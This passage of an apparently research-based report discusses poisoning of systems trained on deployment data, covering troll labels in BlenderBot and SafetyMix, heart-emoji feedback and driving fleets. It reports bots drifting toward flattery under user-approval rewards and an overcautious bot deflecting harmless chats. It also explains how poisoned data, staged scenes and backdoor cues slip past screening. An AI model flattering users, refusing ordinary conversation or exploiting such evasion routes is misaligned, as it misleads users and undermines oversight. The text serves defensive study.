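Users' complaints were a weak filter too. Users flagged about 0.1% of the bot's messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers put the true share at 1.1%. Crowdworkers also rated 46% of the flagged messages as good. These figures imply that users flagged at most about one in twenty of the bot's inappropriate messages.

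Before the launch, Meta had run a small advertised trial, and its participants were much less hostile than the users who came after the launch. News coverage and viral posts, which appeared after the trial, probably attracted people who wanted to provoke the bot. A company that tests its filters on early users may therefore miss problems that more hostile users would expose later.

### How BlenderBot 3x learned from those conversations

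Xu and colleagues used the data to train a new version, BlenderBot 3x, in four steps:

1. Crowdworkers rated about 23,000 messages as good or bad.
2. The researchers trained a reward model, which predicts whether a message is good, on these ratings, users' likes and dislikes, and existing safety data.
3. The reward model labelled the old bot's replies in the public conversations.
4. The researchers trained the new bot to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. They went through three rounds of this training.

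Users' messages mostly served as context, so a troll couldn't write the replies that the bot would imitate. When the researchers trained a smaller version on the human messages as well, the share of its replies that the reward model rated as good fell from about 83% to 79%.

Paid ratings produced a much better reward model than public feedback did. A model trained on 94,000 public likes and dislikes agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. Discarding users whose feedback looked unreliable raised this to 82.0%, but a model trained only on the 23,000 paid ratings reached 88.8%. The comparison somewhat favours the paid ratings, because crowdworkers also labelled the test data. A developer with a limited budget may do better to buy a modest number of careful labels than to keep improving a filter for free ones.

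In the main evaluation, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3. A chatbot can evidently improve by learning from a public that includes many hostile people. However, the evaluation used 213 conversations whose contexts the researchers had judged safe, so it reveals little about how the new bot responded to trolls. In live use, people liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%.

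In tests of the smaller version, training on the reward model's labels raised the share of good replies from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of safe replies in the most hostile contexts fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. A release test based only on the overall score would have passed the bot even though it had become slightly less safe with the people most likely to cause trouble.

Training can also make a bot too cautious. The researchers trained the bot to change the subject with one stock reply whenever the context was unsafe. It gave safe replies 99.4% of the time in the most hostile contexts, but it changed the subject so often elsewhere that only 39.7% of its replies were good. Varying the stock reply and penalising it in harmless conversations brought the share of good replies back to 90.4% and kept the bot just as safe. This result needs some caution because the same classifier picked out the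 unsafe messages for training and measured the bot's safety, so a blind spot in it would have affected both the bot and its test.

### Judging people by their whole record

Ju and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the BlenderBot team, tested ways of screening out hostile users in an experiment called SafetyMix. It went as follows:

1. They took messages that crowdworkers had already labelled as safe or unsafe, and divided them among simulated users with about ten messages each.
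2. They made half of the users trolls. A standard troll gave the wrong label 80% of the time.
3. They trained a small classifier on 200 of the messages, using the labels that the users had given.
4. They tested the classifier on 1,000 other messages with trustworthy labels.

The error rate averages the rates for safe and unsafe messages, so random guessing would produce 50%. The error rate rose from 4% with no trolls to 31% with standard trolls.

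To screen the data, Ju and colleagues split it into parts, trained a model on all but one, and compared the model's predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. They repeated this for each part. They could then discard individual examples on which the model and the user disagreed, or discard everything from users who disagreed with the model too often. They could also combine the two, dropping the worst users first and then the suspicious examples from everyone else.

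| Screening | No trolls | Standard trolls | Trolls who mark hard unsafe text as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Examples only | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Whole users only | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Users and examples | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect removal of mislabelled examples | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined method cut the error from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% that perfect screening would have achieved. It did little harm when there were no trolls.

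Screening works better when it considers all of a person's labels together, because several disagreements are much stronger evidence than one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the screening model disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels, because the model makes mistakes, and with 70% of a troll's. Judging each label separately would discard 20% of the honest labels and miss 30% of the hostile ones. If each user has supplied ten labels, the developer could exclude anyone with five or more disagreements, which would remove about 95% of the trolls and only about 3% of the honest users.

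Discarding whole users also throws away good data from people who are only sometimes hostile, which is why it did worse than the combined method, even against standard trolls.

Ju and colleagues found some support for judging a person's whole record. On 527 messages from people who talked to BlenderBot 3, a score based partly on the sender's other messages identified poor messages more accurately than a score based on each message alone. They didn't study what happens when a developer repeatedly screens data, retrains the chatbot and collects new data.

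### Trolls whose labels look right

Screening increased the error against what Ju and colleagues call gaslight trolls. These users submit only unsafe text that is hard to recognise, such as a cruel remark without swear words, and mark all of it as safe. The error was 21% with no screening and 28% with the combined method.

Judging users by their records works only if the screening model disagrees with trolls more often than with honest users. A model that can't recognise a subtle insult will accept a gaslight troll's label of "safe", so the troll builds up an excellent record. More examples from the same troll don't help, because the model makes the same mistake on each one. The screening model also trains on the trolls' labels, which makes the mistake more likely.

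Screening by example caught only 12% of these trolls' examples, and 71% of the examples it removed were false alarms. Those false alarms may have done harm, because only a tenth of the original messages were unsafe. The honest users therefore probably supplied only about ten correctly labelled unsafe messages, and losing a few of them would matter. Ju and colleagues tentatively suggest that the problem arose partly because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of the difficult text.

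The result for removing whole users is harder to explain, and the researchers don't account for it. Everything this filter removed came from trolls, including 63% of their bad examples, but the error still rose to 38%. At the very least, a developer should judge a filter by how well the resulting model performs as well as by how many trolls it catches.

These results are from 2022 and involved a small classifier and very little data. A current language model would recognise many of the insults that the classifier missed. But the same failure can occur wherever a screening model lacks the knowledge to identify harmful input. The false claims in Hillel and colleagues' experiments are a more recent example of input that a toxicity filter isn't designed to reject.

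### Newer work on users' reactions

Developers have since tried to train chatbots on user reactions at a much larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. The researchers built a reward model to predict which replies would get a heart, then combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

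In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them. It also scored worse on helpfulness and safety, even though nobody had attacked it. Strong training for hearts could teach a model to end conversations with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues had tried filtering out examples that taught the reward model to penalise proper refusals, but this helped only slightly. They kept adversarial examples in the data and relied on the safety reward to counteract them.

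Han and colleagues also propose using the predicted number of hearts as a release test. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the predictions correlated closely with the hearts that users gave (0.95, where 1 is perfect). However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts. Once a developer trains a chatbot that way, a high score may show only that the training worked. Han and colleagues recommend combining the test with other checks because the score mainly captures a positive tone.

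*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), also from Meta, describes a more cautious use of user ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when thanks and good wishes are common, so a model that predicted their ratings came to favour flattery. Users also often rated the final answer but not the clarifying question before it, so the model came to favour long answers over useful questions. The developers stopped using these predictions directly as a reward and kept them as one of several scores for ranking possible replies.

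People's responses to a chatbot's replies are another possible signal. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that the prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts, partly because some users praise a model for answering a request it should have refused. Training on praise and complaints gave mixed results. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) reply in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the feedback is useful and that the usual tests miss its benefits. On real conversations, a large model fixed the problem a user had complained about in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and in 70% when it didn't.

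They then asked another language model to choose between the two answers in cases where only the first had fixed the problem. It chose correctly just 34% of the time, or 54% when a smaller model had written the answers. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers used an automated check to identify which answers had fixed the problem, and its results agreed only weakly with human judgement on real conversations. Still, many companies use language models to grade new versions, and such a grader could reject a real improvement or miss a real fault.

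### How selection can favour an attacker

An upload trigger discards nearly all of a fleet's recordings, but this protects the fleet against staged events only if the trigger discards staged clips at least as often as ordinary ones. It may discard them less often, because triggers select unusual moments and staged events are almost always unusual.

Let $p$ be the share of staged clips among everything the cars see, $a$ the fraction of staged clips that the trigger keeps, and $b$ the fraction of ordinary clips that it keeps. The share after selection is

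$$p' = \frac{a\,p}{a\,p + b\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose 1 clip in 10 million is staged, and the trigger keeps 50% of staged clips but only 0.01% of ordinary ones. In 10 billion clips, 1,000 are staged. The trigger keeps 500 of these and about a million ordinary clips, so the staged share rises to about 0.05%. This 5,000-fold increase is the ratio of the two rates, $a/b$.

The trigger has thrown away half of the staged clips, but it still helps the attacker because it has thrown away nearly all of the ordinary clips that would have diluted the rest. This selection helps the attacker much less if an attack's success depends on the number of bad examples rather than their share, as some of the experiments on language models suggest.

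To cancel the gain, a later filter would have to reject 99.98% of the staged clips while keeping all the ordinary ones. A filter that rejects both kinds at the same rate leaves the staged clips' share unchanged, however strict it is.

Chatbot developers face the same problem. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages received a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share of such messages in their training data to 10%. Their million training examples included 100,000 with hearts, which would normally take about 100 million messages to collect. If a coordinated group had given 1,000 of those hearts, the messages it chose would have risen from 0.001% of all messages to 0.1% of the training data.

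Developers still need triggers, because a random sample would contain almost nothing except uneventful driving. But they can collect a random sample as well and compare how often each kind of scene appears in it and in the triggered uploads. A strange scene that makes up a noticeable share of one street's uploads but never appears in the random sample deserves a closer look.

### Honest drivers with bad habits

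Most bad examples in a fleet's data probably come from people who mean no harm. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai whose drivers supervise the software and take over when necessary. Each takeover triggers a recording of the 30 seconds before it and the 30 seconds after. After removing faulty recordings, the researchers had 11,162 takeovers to learn from.

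A policy trained to copy what the driver did would learn to react late, because drivers often take over too late. They also take over when the software is doing nothing wrong. More than a third of the takeovers concerned navigation, so takeovers aren't always evidence of danger.

Ren and colleagues instead generated alternative paths for the seconds before each takeover. Some moved the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps, and others were variations on the software's plans. A scoring model, trained on good driving and on the fact that a takeover had followed the recorded path, then ranked the alternatives. If the best one scored clearly higher than the recorded path, it became the new training target. The researchers changed targets only in the six seconds before a takeover, so the targets for normal driving stayed the same.

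In simulated versions of real scenes, the original policy succeeded 70.87% of the time. Copying the drivers raised this to 75.30%, and using the rescored targets raised it to 81.60%. Learning from even flawed corrections therefore helped, but judging them first more than doubled the improvement. The researchers did not report whether the improvement carried over to real roads.

This method deals with mistakes, but a dishonest driver would test it in a different way. Someone who repeatedly took over for no reason would mark good driving as suspect. If they then did something harmful, that would become one of the alternatives, and the scoring model would have to recognise it as bad.

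Habits that most drivers share are harder to correct. Suppose 80% of drivers roll through a certain stop sign. A screening model trained on these drivers will predict rolling, so the 20% who stop won't match its prediction. Screening by agreement would then remove the drivers who stop, and the policy would learn only from those who roll. To avoid this, the developer needs a standard that doesn't come from the drivers' own behavior, such as traffic law.

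### Choosing whom to imitate

Tesla doesn't publish how it identifies the high-quality driving that its network imitates. A developer could choose drivers by their crash records, but most bad drivers go a long time without a crash, and rolling through a stop sign rarely causes one. Counting hard braking gives more data, but it penalises people who brake hard because somebody else made a mistake, and their driving is among the most valuable to learn from. A prankster who steps into the road could lower the scores of drivers who responded correctly.

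Hiring professional drivers avoids some of these problems, but it costs money, and they will meet fewer rare events than a large fleet does. Developers can also judge each manoeuvre separately, so they can use a good response from a mediocre driver. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, point out that a driving log contains only one human path through each scene and no label for its quality. They train a model to score a range of alternative paths, much as Ren and colleagues do.

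Record-based screening has some advantages in a fleet. A car may supply thousands of manoeuvres, compared with about ten messages per user in SafetyMix, so the evidence builds up quickly. A bad record is also harder to escape, because a dishonest owner would need another car, not just the free new account that a troll can open.

But a long record can also hide a narrow attack. Suppose an owner slows down for no reason at the same junction 600 times a year. If the car records 30,000 manoeuvres in that time, the odd ones make up 2%, and the owner looks like an excellent driver. A limit on how much one car can contribute about one place would work better. With a limit of five clips, an attacker would need 50 cars to supply 250 examples.

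Scoring drivers or vehicles on their past record doesn't catch events that strangers stage on the street, because the clips come from many uninvolved cars with good scores.

### Checking the labels

Robot developers depend heavily on labels that mark attempts as successes or failures, and checking them takes fairly little work. If an operator marks ten failed attempts as successes and a second person reviews a random 10% of all attempts, the chance of reviewing at least one of the ten is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. Reviewing 26% of the attempts raises that chance to 95%. One wrong label might be an honest mistake, but it gives the developer a reason to check everything else from the same operator.

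Ju and colleagues screened their own crowdworkers by slipping in a conversation whose correct label they already knew and discarding all the work of anyone who got it wrong. A robot company could do the same with recorded attempts. But an operator who sabotages only one particular task might still label every test attempt correctly.

Neither check helps when a scene is labelled correctly but is misleading, as with the billboards that matched the colour of the traffic lights. Reviewers would have to work out why the scene occurred, which is much harder than identifying what it contains.

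### Simulation and shadow tests

A simulator lets developers put a new policy through the same dangerous scene many times and see what happens next, so it is good at catching faults that somebody has already thought to test for. Developers can also remove an object from the scene and check whether the car's behaviour changes. This would reveal a harmful dependence on a billboard, for example, but only if somebody already suspected it.

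Test scenes often come from the same fleet as the training data, so a test can favour a corrupted policy. Xu and colleagues set aside 8% of the public ratings for testing. If a car company did this with its uploads, about 40 of the 500 staged clips in the earlier example would end up in the test. If the test rewards matching the recorded behaviour, a policy that had learned what the attacker wanted to teach would score higher on those clips than one that hadn't. SafetyMix avoided this problem by using separate test data with trustworthy labels. A fleet developer could do the same with scenes that its own staff had recorded or checked.

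In shadow mode, a developer can find many of a new policy's ordinary mistakes without putting anybody at risk. But a human is still driving, so the developer never sees where the new policy's choices would have led. A policy that has picked up a bad habit common among drivers will also look fine, because it agrees with most of them.

Averages can hide a local fault. In the earlier example, a campaign raises needless stops at one junction from 5% of passes to 10%. If a fleet car passes every ten minutes, that adds only about seven needless stops a day. In a fleet that makes a million junction passes a day, the overall rate would rise by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

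The developer could compare the old and new policies at each junction separately. After about three days with each policy, it would have an 80% chance of detecting the change, the same as the attackers. With 10,000 junctions and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, though, chance alone would produce about 500 false alarms. A second test on new data would reduce these to about 25, but there would be only a 64% chance that both tests flagged the real fault. Somebody would then have to look at the remaining junctions one by one.

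A backdoor would escape even this if the attacker had taken the cue away once the cars had recorded it.
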